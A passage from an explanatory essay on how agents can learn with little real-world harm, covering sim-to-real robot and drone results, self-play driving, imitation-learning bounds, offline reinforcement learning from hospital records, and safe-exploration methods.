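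Some of the failures are not due to the reality gap at all. When Li and colleagues tested π0.5 at hanging a mug, it succeeded 34% of the time in the simulator and 10% in reality. Of the 90 percentage points missing in reality, 66 were already missing in the simulator, so the policy had never mastered the task. Putting a banana on a plate is the opposite case, since the policy had nearly mastered it in simulation and then failed most real attempts. (The simulated tests kept the background and lighting fixed, which made them easier.)

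The best evidence points to vision as the cause of such drops. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on 25 real demonstrations with a banana on one part of the table and 25 simulated ones with it on another. The policy succeeded in 6 of 10 real attempts. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with images from its camera. After retraining, the policy succeeded in all 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the experiment changed only the images and kept the recorded actions the same.

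Marangola and colleagues found something similar with the peg. They tried several ready-made networks for turning images into input for the policy, keeping the simulated physics the same. With the best network, the robot succeeded 82% of the time in the simulator and 67% in reality. With two others, it succeeded about 73% of the time in the simulator but only 3% and 10% in reality.

The effect of simulated contact is harder to determine, because none of these projects replaced it with real contact while keeping the images the same. In the simulated tests by Li and colleagues, the two best systems nearly always picked things up, and most failures came afterwards, when the robot had to line up a mug with a hook or a spout with a bowl. When the task was to stack three cubes, success fell from 93% at the first pick to 47% by the end. These results show that precise alignment is difficult, but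 not that the simulator models it incorrectly.

Planning seems to be the easiest of the three to learn in simulation. Without the task-level part of its library, He and colleagues' robot never completed the drawer task, even when it had the part on individual movements. With both parts, it succeeded in half its attempts.

More random variation in training may help with vision, but only up to a point. In one test by Li and colleagues, a real banana could start anywhere within a 10 cm range. The robot succeeded in 10% of attempts when training did not vary the objects' positions, 30% when it varied them over 10 cm, 50% over 20 cm and 40% over 30 cm. Each setting had only ten attempts, so the difference between 50% and 40% is one attempt. The wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, so we can't attribute the improvement to variety alone.

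### Driving learned by self-play

The strongest simulated results for learning without human examples come from driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, filled a simulated town with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by copies of one policy. Each copy earned rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for faults such as collisions and running red lights. The program varied the size of these penalties, so some drivers were cautious and others reckless, and no driver could tell which kind the others were. In under ten days the copies drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and their crashes harmed nobody.

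The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks it had never practised on, two of which start from recordings of real traffic. It beat the best earlier systems on each, including those designed for that benchmark. On the largest, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these, and that most of the others happened because a simulated driver swerved into it or the scene began with a collision.

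Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test the policy on roads. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. They report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but the policy was driving among copies of itself in simulation. The 44,097 scenes last 8 to 14 seconds each, for a total of about 100 to 170 hours. That is far too little to show that a car is safe, since human drivers typically go for years without a serious crash.

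Cars that practise only with one another may also learn habits that human drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Sisask and colleagues, who want to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, found that it often drove through stop signs when no one was coming, partly because they had chosen to treat stop signs as yield signs in training. But in 14% of the 117 violations they watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. On one standard test, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the policy they were trying to match. This difference shows that the method is not yet easy to reproduce, but it doesn't discredit the original result, because their models were about a tenth of the size and had trained on a different map.

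*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to camera images, using a self-play policy as the teacher. The researchers adapted the system to realistic images and tested it, again on a benchmark rather than a road. It scored 14.6 points higher than a system that had only imitated recorded driving. It slowed behind a braking car and then went round it, which the other system had not learned to do because such situations were rare in its data.

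### Drone racing

In 2022 a racing drone called Swift, which had learned to fly in simulation, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in real head-to-head races (Kaufmann et al., *Nature*, 2023). But its designers had also used a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone with external cameras, to teach it about the errors in its own sensing. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a later drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

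The clearest success came at a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, which had a single forward-facing camera, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning system. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. Its three opponents have no recorded times against it, presumably because they failed to finish, and the drone has none for the final.

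The researchers trained most of the networks they raced in simulations that varied nearly all the drone's physical properties by 40% or 50%. This variation was useful, because measurements from the fastest lap sometimes fell more than 30% outside the basic model's predictions and the drone still flew well. They also trained several networks that traded speed for safety. The most reliable completed 38 of 43 real flights.

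The simulator predicted the drones' real lap times closely but their crash rate poorly. It did not accurately model the errors a drone makes when estimating its position from camera images, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. Predicting crashes matters more for avoiding harm than predicting lap times, and a simulator that is accurate about normal performance can still be wrong about accidents.

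The network also had not learned to avoid other drones. It came third in a race between four autonomous drones, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to this limitation.

### Real measurements behind simulated training

Several of these policies never practised on a real robot, but their designers still needed data from the real world. Marangola and colleagues measured their arm and camera, and gave the best policy from each training run five real attempts before choosing which one to test fully. Li and colleagues took 10 to 20 photographs of each scene and started from π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence had trained partly on data from real robots. Yang and colleagues worked out the position of their humanoid's camera by having the robot move its arms in front of it.

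Hardly any of this was dangerous. Taking photographs is harmless, a robot arm can move slowly in an empty space, and a few failed attempts to insert a peg do little damage.

The drones were riskier. A crash or repair could shift the camera on its flexible mount, and even a small change in its angle spoiled the drone's estimate of its position. Bahnam and colleagues would then fly the course with one of their safer networks and recalculate the angle from the images, so the correction did not require another crash.

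Dangerous behaviour is harder to measure. To find out how a car skids on ice, someone has to make one skid, preferably on an empty test track. Builders of airliner simulators have the same problem with full stalls. But later learners don't have to repeat the measurements, just as they didn't have to repeat NASA's lunar research flights.

### Better models or live practice

To find out what a simulator gets wrong, researchers first need to separate problems with vision from problems with contact. They could let a policy control a real arm while showing it simulated images, using sensors to track the real objects so that the simulator can draw them in the same positions. If a policy that normally fails to insert a peg now succeeds, the problem was vision, and better simulated images should fix it. If it still jams the peg, the cause is more likely to be contact, friction or delay.

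The next step would be to compare three ways of using 20 hours of work with a real robot. All the policies would start with the same simulated training. For the first group, engineers would use the 20 hours to photograph the workplace, test the motors and measure how objects slide and collide, then improve the simulator and retrain the policies. For the second, they would improve the simulator with 20 hours of recordings of a different robot attempting the task. The third group would train on the real robot for 20 hours while a person corrected them, a method that has produced perfect scores on some delicate tasks. Researchers would then test every policy on new objects in a new room.

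If measurements improved the policies as much as live practice did, closing the remaining gap would require better models. If recordings of another robot were needed to match live practice, the policies would have been missing feedback from the world, which one robot can collect for many. If live practice still improved the policies more, even when the engineers had 200 hours instead of 20, that would be good evidence that a robot needs feedback on its own actions in the real world.

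The tests would have to be much larger than those of 2026. Researchers would need about 260 attempts per method to have a 90% chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one. Most of the results above rest on 10 to 30 attempts. Researchers should also record broken objects, excessive force and near-collisions separately from ordinary failures.

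## How far an agent can learn from records of past behaviour

Hospitals, airlines and software companies hold extensive records of what people did and what happened next. An agent that could learn everything it needed from those records would harm nobody while learning. How much an agent can learn this way depends largely on whether it only has to predict or also has to act.

### Predicting a hurricane and ordering an evacuation

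Hurricane forecasting shows how much a model can learn from records. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The model has also done well on new storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, the model's forecasts of storms' paths in the 2026 season were beating the US National Hurricane Center's by up to 30% at five days, while the two were about equally accurate on storms' strength. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western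 Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

The comparison with the Hurricane Center makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the centre gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady from one update to the next. Learning from records also doesn't guarantee success. Lowry notes that a European AI model was good at predicting storms' paths in 2025 but worse at predicting their strength than a simple historical average.

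A hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone forecasts. The record of each past storm therefore shows exactly what a forecasting model should have predicted, and a bad forecast during training has no effect on the weather.

A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town can learn from the record what happened after the last order, but not what would have happened after the opposite order. If the town has never evacuated, nobody knows how long its roads would take to clear. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning to act from records as answering such "what if" questions about actions that differ from those in the data.

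### Copying an expert

An agent can avoid many "what if" questions by copying an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, designers train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But when the policy runs, its own actions determine which situations it meets. Suppose a car trained on recordings of a good driver drifts slightly to the right. The good driver never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the car may drift further.

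Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a share e of the situations the expert meets. Then

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²e.

One factor of T appears because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and the other because that mistake may lead to errors at every later step.

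With T = 100 steps and e = 0.01, the bound on extra cost is 100, which is already the most that 100 steps can cost in total. With 200 steps and the same e, the bound is 400, twice the possible maximum. In both cases the theorem gives no assurance that the agent will perform well, though this doesn't mean that it will fail.

Total failure is possible, though. A policy that always errs on the first of 100 steps and never on the rest has an error rate of 1%, but that first mistake could ruin the whole run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less extreme example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the program is always given the correct previous item and errs 1% of the time. In use, it is given its own previous output, so one mistake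 makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. Over 100 items, the paper's formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes instead of one.

In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, the policy acts and the expert says what the policy should have done in each situation it reached. The designers add those answers to the record, retrain the policy and repeat. The record then includes the car drifting to the right, along with the expert's advice to steer left. If e is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

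The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout.

| Steps | Largest possible total cost | Bound for cloning | Bound with expert answers, u = 1 | Bound with expert answers, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake. If a single mistake can ruin every step that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

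DAgger also brings back live practice, because the policy has to make mistakes before the expert can say what it should have done. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes do no harm. On a real road, a person would have to take over to prevent a crash.

### A better guarantee for imitation

For more than a decade, this analysis was a standard argument for letting the learner act. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that learning from records alone can work much better than the analysis implies. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to an action the expert took. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

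One way to bound the loss from imitating an expert is to consider whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until it departs, the two behave identically, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. A departure can lose at most the value of the whole run, so if a task has T steps, each worth at most 1, the expected loss is at most T × p. A low error rate per step can hide a high p. In a 100-step task, a policy that always errs on its first step and nowhere else has an error rate of only 1% per step, but its p is 100%.

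They then prove that p shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the task is. Suppose designers are choosing among a million candidate policies for a 100-step task and want 95% confidence. The expected loss is then at most about 14,000/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so 14,000 demonstrations would keep the loss to about one step's worth of reward. A 200-step task would need 28,000, twice as many, whereas under the older analysis doubling the length of the task quadruples the number needed.

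The result holds only when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as modern neural networks usually do. Foster, Block and Misra also prove that, under these conditions, no method with live access to the expert can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not need more demonstrations.

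If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. A more common problem is that the expert may use information the record leaves out. A surgeon feels how firm the tissue is, and a policy trained only on video can't match actions that depend on that firmness, however many videos are used. Foster, Block and Misra accept that live correction probably helps in practice, and think theorists' assumptions are often too coarse to explain why.

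### Actions that nobody took

A policy that copies an expert perfectly is only as good as the expert. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by learning from both the recorded actions and their results. For example, if one doctor's patients do best in the first hours of treatment and another's do best later, an agent might learn to follow the first doctor's approach early on and the second's afterwards, even though neither doctor ever combined them.

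Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. They learn it by moving each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′, including those nobody in the record took there.

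Taking the maximum makes the estimates too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 50, but the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 65 on average, so the agent will choose that action and expect about 15 more than it will get. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the error then passes back into the estimates for earlier situations.

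An agent that learns by live trial can correct a wrong estimate of an action's value by taking the action and observing the reward. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an offline agent, which learns only from records, cannot correct itself this way, and that the results can be catastrophic. Suppose every driver in a record took a certain bend at between 40 and 80 km/h, and the faster ones arrived sooner. An agent that extends the trend will conclude that 150 km/h is better still, and the record will contain no evidence against this.

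*SMAC* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy. Designers can keep the policy close to the recorded actions, leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum, or make the agent pessimistic about actions it knows little about. A simple form of pessimism is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average V(s′) − Γ(s, a),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation and Γ is a penalty that grows as the record gets thinner. For example, let the penalty be 40 divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears. An action with 400 recorded uses and an average result of 60 scores 60 − 2 = 58. An action with four uses and an average result of 70 scores 70 − 20 = 50, so the agent prefers the well-tested one.

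Pessimism about untried actions is the opposite of the approach in R-max, an exploration method that assumes they will turn out well. Optimism makes sense when an agent can try an action and find out it was wrong. An agent that learns only from records can't do that, so pessimism makes more sense for it.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved that a pessimistic agent's loss depends only on how well the record covers what the best policy would do. The record can include few examples of bad actions, because the agent's penalty for uncertainty keeps it away from them. For an important class of problems, they also proved that no method can do much better with the same record.

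The record must still include the actions the best policy would take. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a guarantee in which each action in each situation adds to the loss in proportion to d*/√d, where d* is how often the best policy would take that action there and d is how often it appears in the record. If an action appears a hundredth as often in one record as in another of the same size, it adds ten times as much to the loss.

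Theorists often summarise coverage as the largest ratio between how often the target policy would take an action and how often that action appears in the record. If the best policy gives a drug in 20% of cases and doctors gave it in 2%, the ratio is 10. If doctors never gave it, the ratio is infinite, and Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. A pessimistic agent will then stick to what the doctors did, which is fairly safe but prevents it from discovering the better treatment.

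### When even good records are not enough

Learning can fail even when coverage looks excellent. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied tasks of H steps in which d known features describe every situation and action. They made two generous assumptions:

- The value of every policy is a weighted sum of the features, Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and θ the unknown weights.
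- The record covers the features as evenly as possible. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is 1/d, the highest it can be.

These assumptions make learning easy for a one-step task, but in longer tasks even estimating how good a given policy is can provably take on the order of (d/2)^H recorded steps, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in the task. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Estimates are worked out backwards from the end of the task, and errors can multiply at each step. The same difficulty applies to finding a good policy.

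A record can cover every feature evenly and still leave out many combinations of situation and action. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed much stronger coverage. In their first theorem, every combination of situation and action appears in the record at least a sixteenth as often as it would under any policy, so the coverage ratio C is at most 16. The learner also knows that each policy's true values are given by one of two functions. Even so, in the worst case every method needs on the order of S^(1/3) recorded steps to find a good policy, where S is the number of possible situations. For 10¹⁸ situations, that is about a million steps, up to a constant factor.

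The difficulty arises because the record can contain too much. It may include situations that no policy could ever reach, and misleading patterns in those can hide how the reachable ones work. A second theorem covers records that real policies produced, which can't include unreachable situations. The number of steps needed is then at least on the order of

min{S^(1/3) / (log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))}.

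So it must grow either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the task.

The researchers built these worst cases to be hard, and driving or medicine may not be like them. Learning from records becomes feasible under stronger assumptions about how values at one step relate to values at the next. But designers can rarely check those assumptions, so a large and varied record alone doesn't prove that a policy will work.

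### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. An agent can't learn the right doses by trial and error, because some of its early patients would die.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to train an agent to choose doses for patients with sepsis, using records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions at one American hospital. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and the doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. The agent received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

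The researchers then checked its recommendations against about 79,000 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They estimated that the agent's policy was better than the doctors'. Deaths were also least common among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. On average, the agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had used.

Researchers have criticised this way of judging a policy. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, asks whether the agent had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions. Suppose a ward has 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones. Without a drug, 10% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe patients would die. The drug cuts each risk by a quarter. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones.

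| | Patients | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 90 | 24.75 | 27.5% |
| Not given the drug | 110 | 17 | 15.5% |

A helpful drug can look deadly if doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients and the record doesn't show who those patients were. More records of the same kind won't correct this error. Pessimism, which penalises actions with little data behind them, won't either, because the penalty shrinks as the number of patients grows. Jin and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that what happens next depends only on the recorded situation and action. Komorowski and colleagues reduced it by describing each patient with 48 variables, but a doctor at the bedside may notice something those variables miss.

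Gottesman and colleagues also ask how much of a large record bears on the new policy. Analysts commonly estimate how well a policy would do by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to follow it. If a doctor has a 50% chance of matching the agent at each of 18 decisions over three days, all 18 will match for about one patient in 262,144. In a record of 79,000 patients, we would expect 0.3 such patients. Analysts can relax the requirement for an exact match, but the estimate may still depend on a small and unusual group of patients.

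*Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) again used old records, this time to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions in four kinds of hazardous situation. The system made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of them, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for hypothetical patients, and found that seeing the system's advice influenced the doses they chose. That influence makes it more important to know whether the advice is right, but neither study could show this because neither changed a real patient's treatment.

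In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues applied a similar approach to diabetes. They trained a system on hospital records to recommend insulin doses, then tested it on 16 inpatients. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but there was no comparison group, and blood sugar often falls in hospital anyway. Insulin dosing is also an easier case than sepsis treatment, because blood sugar responds within hours and doctors can correct a bad dose, whereas survival gives only one result per patient.

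Steier argues that nobody should use a policy learned from hospital records without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice. For sepsis, the best way to get that confidence would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors with or without the policy's advice. The records would then have replaced the agent's early, random trials, but the agent would still have needed a first live test.

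### Practising inside a model made from recordings

Records have worked much better in a video game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. To get diamonds, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Over a task that long, the older bound would guarantee that cloning adds at most one step's worth of error only if the error rate were below 1 in 400 million.

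Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next image on the screen from the earlier images and the player's actions. The agent then used the resulting model as a simulator and practised inside it by reinforcement learning, so the feedback on its actions came from the simulator instead of the game itself. To discourage the agent from exploiting the model's mistakes, the researchers penalised it for straying too far from what human players did.

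In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. This is impressive for an agent that had never played, but it is far from competence as defined here. Minecraft players also try many things and die often, since dying has few consequences for them, so their recordings probably cover mistakes better than a hospital's records do.

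Designers can follow training on records with a limited amount of live practice, as several of the 2026 robot projects described earlier did. This switch can be risky, because pessimism may make the agent worse at first. Suppose a good action is worth 60, but a pessimistic agent values it at 40. During live practice the agent tries a mediocre action, finds that it is worth 50, and switches to it. It will eventually learn better, but until then it performs worse than when it started. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto et al., 2023) reduces this problem by not letting the agent's estimates fall below the value of a known policy, such as the one that produced the record. *SMAC* is a newer method for the same transition. A temporary drop in performance matters little for a robot sorting groceries, but it could be dangerous for an agent that adjusts drug doses.

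### Who paid for the errors in the record

An agent that learns from records does no harm while learning, but somebody may have been harmed to produce them. In the sepsis records, the evidence that a dose was wrong comes from patients who were harmed by receiving it. Using their records harms nobody further, and ignoring them would seem wasteful. But the method relies on harm that has already happened, so it doesn't show that the agent could have learned without any.

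The harm in these records would often have happened anyway. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind, but the storms would have occurred whether or not anyone trained a forecasting model on them. Most doctors in the sepsis records were trying to cure their patients, not running experiments. One person's error can also teach many others, as when the heart surgeons learned from their colleagues' failures.

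An agent can't learn to do something new from records of past behaviour alone. Surgeons' records of open gallbladder removal covered little of what they needed to know for the keyhole operation. They learned the rest by operating on patients in the first few years of keyhole surgery, and some of those patients were harmed.

Records of competent people have a different gap, because they contain few serious errors. At recent rates, collecting 100 bile duct injuries would take 33,000 to 125,000 recorded gallbladder removals. Recoveries from smaller errors may be scarce too. If an expert gets into difficulty once in 1,000 actions and a learner once in 50, the learner will be in difficulty 20 times as often as the expert's record shows. A driving system trained only to imitate recorded traffic had this problem when it failed to go round a braking car.

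Designers can deliberately add small errors to demonstrations where these are harmless. In *DART*, Laskey and colleagues (2017) slightly disturbed the expert's controls during demonstrations, so that the recordings included small mistakes and the expert's corrections. Records from trainees and reports of near misses can serve the same purpose. If a surgeon starts to clear tissue around the wrong duct but notices and stops before injuring the patient, the video is useful, provided that somebody keeps it and labels the mistake.

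Records of failures can also make later exploration safer. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to overestimate each action's chance of leading to catastrophic failure and to avoid the riskiest actions. In simulated robot tasks, this cut catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. They note that an agent that can detect danger only by failing has to fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. Their method can also start from existing records, so the agent can learn partly from others' failures.

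## Can an agent learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them?

Some dangers are not in any records. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice.

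Suppose the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. If Heaven is on the left, the agent gets there with probability p, and if Heaven is on the right, with probability 1 − p. A guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the agent can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities, which is at most 1/2. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which side Heaven is on. It could find out by trying an action, but by then it would be too late to use the information.

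The agent can break the tie only with information it did not get by trying the two actions. If someone has labelled the actions and such labels are right 90% of the time, an agent that follows them has a 90% chance of reaching Heaven. If the agent knows of a third action that does nothing, it can always take that action and be certain to avoid Hell, but it will never reach Heaven.

### Why trying everything ends badly

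Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result about agents that never stop looking for something better. It rests on three assumptions:

- The agent acts forever without being reset, and it can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- The agent is "asymptotically optimal". In every such environment, with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it then is.
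- The true environment contains "no Heaven", meaning that no course of action leads towards near-maximal rewards forever.

Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a plan of fixed length has at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or without any recurring opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

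In the proof, an agent has tried some plan 1,000 times and gained nothing. In one possible world, identical to the real one so far, the 1,001st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop at 1,000 attempts, or at any other number. It therefore keeps trying every plan, including the dangerous ones. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

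One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal by not jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually jump to test whether it could fly.

The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction takes, so it doesn't show that any particular robot will destroy itself within its working life. It also doesn't apply to an agent that weighs far-fetched possibilities by their probability and eventually decides that further experiments aren't worth the risk. Such an agent gives up the guarantee, so it may miss something good.

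Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that gives up the guarantee in a different way, by leaving all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it does what it currently estimates is best. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero, and Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. But if the mentor never tries the best course of action, Mentee may never discover it.

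Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, about a fifth of which held traps that would lose the agent 30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But the safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself while doing what it mistakenly thinks best.

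### Known constraints

Other methods of safe exploration also give the agent something that Heaven or Hell leaves out. Designers can tell it what to avoid, give it an action known to be safe, let it assume that similar situations carry similar risks, or give it someone to ask.

Researchers usually express what to avoid as a constrained decision problem. The agent should

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ χ,

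where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is a cost and χ is a limit. If a failure costs 1 and ends the attempt, the expected cost is simply the probability of failing in an attempt.

If designers can list the dangers in advance, as with the robot helicopter described earlier, the agent can avoid everything on the list. The problem is harder when the agent starts without a list.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues worked on a harder version in 2020, using the method described earlier, which is designed to overestimate danger. Before each step, their agent samples up to 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of leading to failure. In their main comparison, the limit was a 3% chance of failure per attempt, or about 15 failures in 500 attempts. When they set the limit to zero, the simulated robots still failed quite a few times early on because the danger estimates were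 still poor. The average failure rate generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 attempts.

### A safe fallback

Designers can instead give the agent a safe option to fall back on. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), the agent starts in a situation where at least one available action is certain to keep it safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that switches to a known safe policy as its uncertainty about what will happen builds up.

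Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, trained the fallback itself, a safety policy that practised bringing a system back to a stable state for at least two million steps in simulation. They then froze this policy and trained a second one to reach targets. At each step, a program estimated how long the safety policy would take to recover in the worst 10% of cases, and put it in control if that time was too long. The researchers compare this to hikers, who can explore unfamiliar hills because they already know how not to fall.

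The method was tested on a cart that has to balance a pole and on a simulated drone. Doing nothing is unsafe for both, because the pole falls over and the drone drops. In the worst runs, the cart made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the drone made 7 in a million, while some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for an agent trained without protection, partly because some targets were close to the end of the track. The drone reached nearly as many targets as one trained without protection.

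All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the program had switched too late. The quality of the earlier practice also mattered a great deal. One of the cart's four safety policies led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25. A stricter switching rule prevented every mistake, but the cart then reached few of its targets.

Some methods rely on a fallback policy that causes fewer violations than the rules allow, and use the remaining allowance to explore. Suppose the rules allow a violation on 5% of steps and the fallback causes one on 2%. The agent can then try something unknown on about 3% of steps and still obey the rules on average, even if every unknown action turns out to be a violation. This is acceptable only when each violation is tolerable, such as a late delivery, and not when a violation could kill someone.

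### Similar situations

If similar situations carry similar risks, an agent can judge some actions without trying them. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that starts in a known safe area and gradually extends it. It counts a new situation s as safe if it knows enough about a nearby one, s′:

l(s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety margin at s′, h is the smallest acceptable margin, and L is the fastest the margin can change with distance. Suppose a robot needs a margin of 2, has a margin of at least 10 where it stands, and assumes that the margin can't fall by more than 4 per metre. It can move up to 2 metres, measure again and extend the safe area further. If the assumption is correct, the robot stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designers choose δ.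 But if the margin can fall by 8 per metre, only the first metre is guaranteed to be safe, and the robot could get into danger while following the rule.

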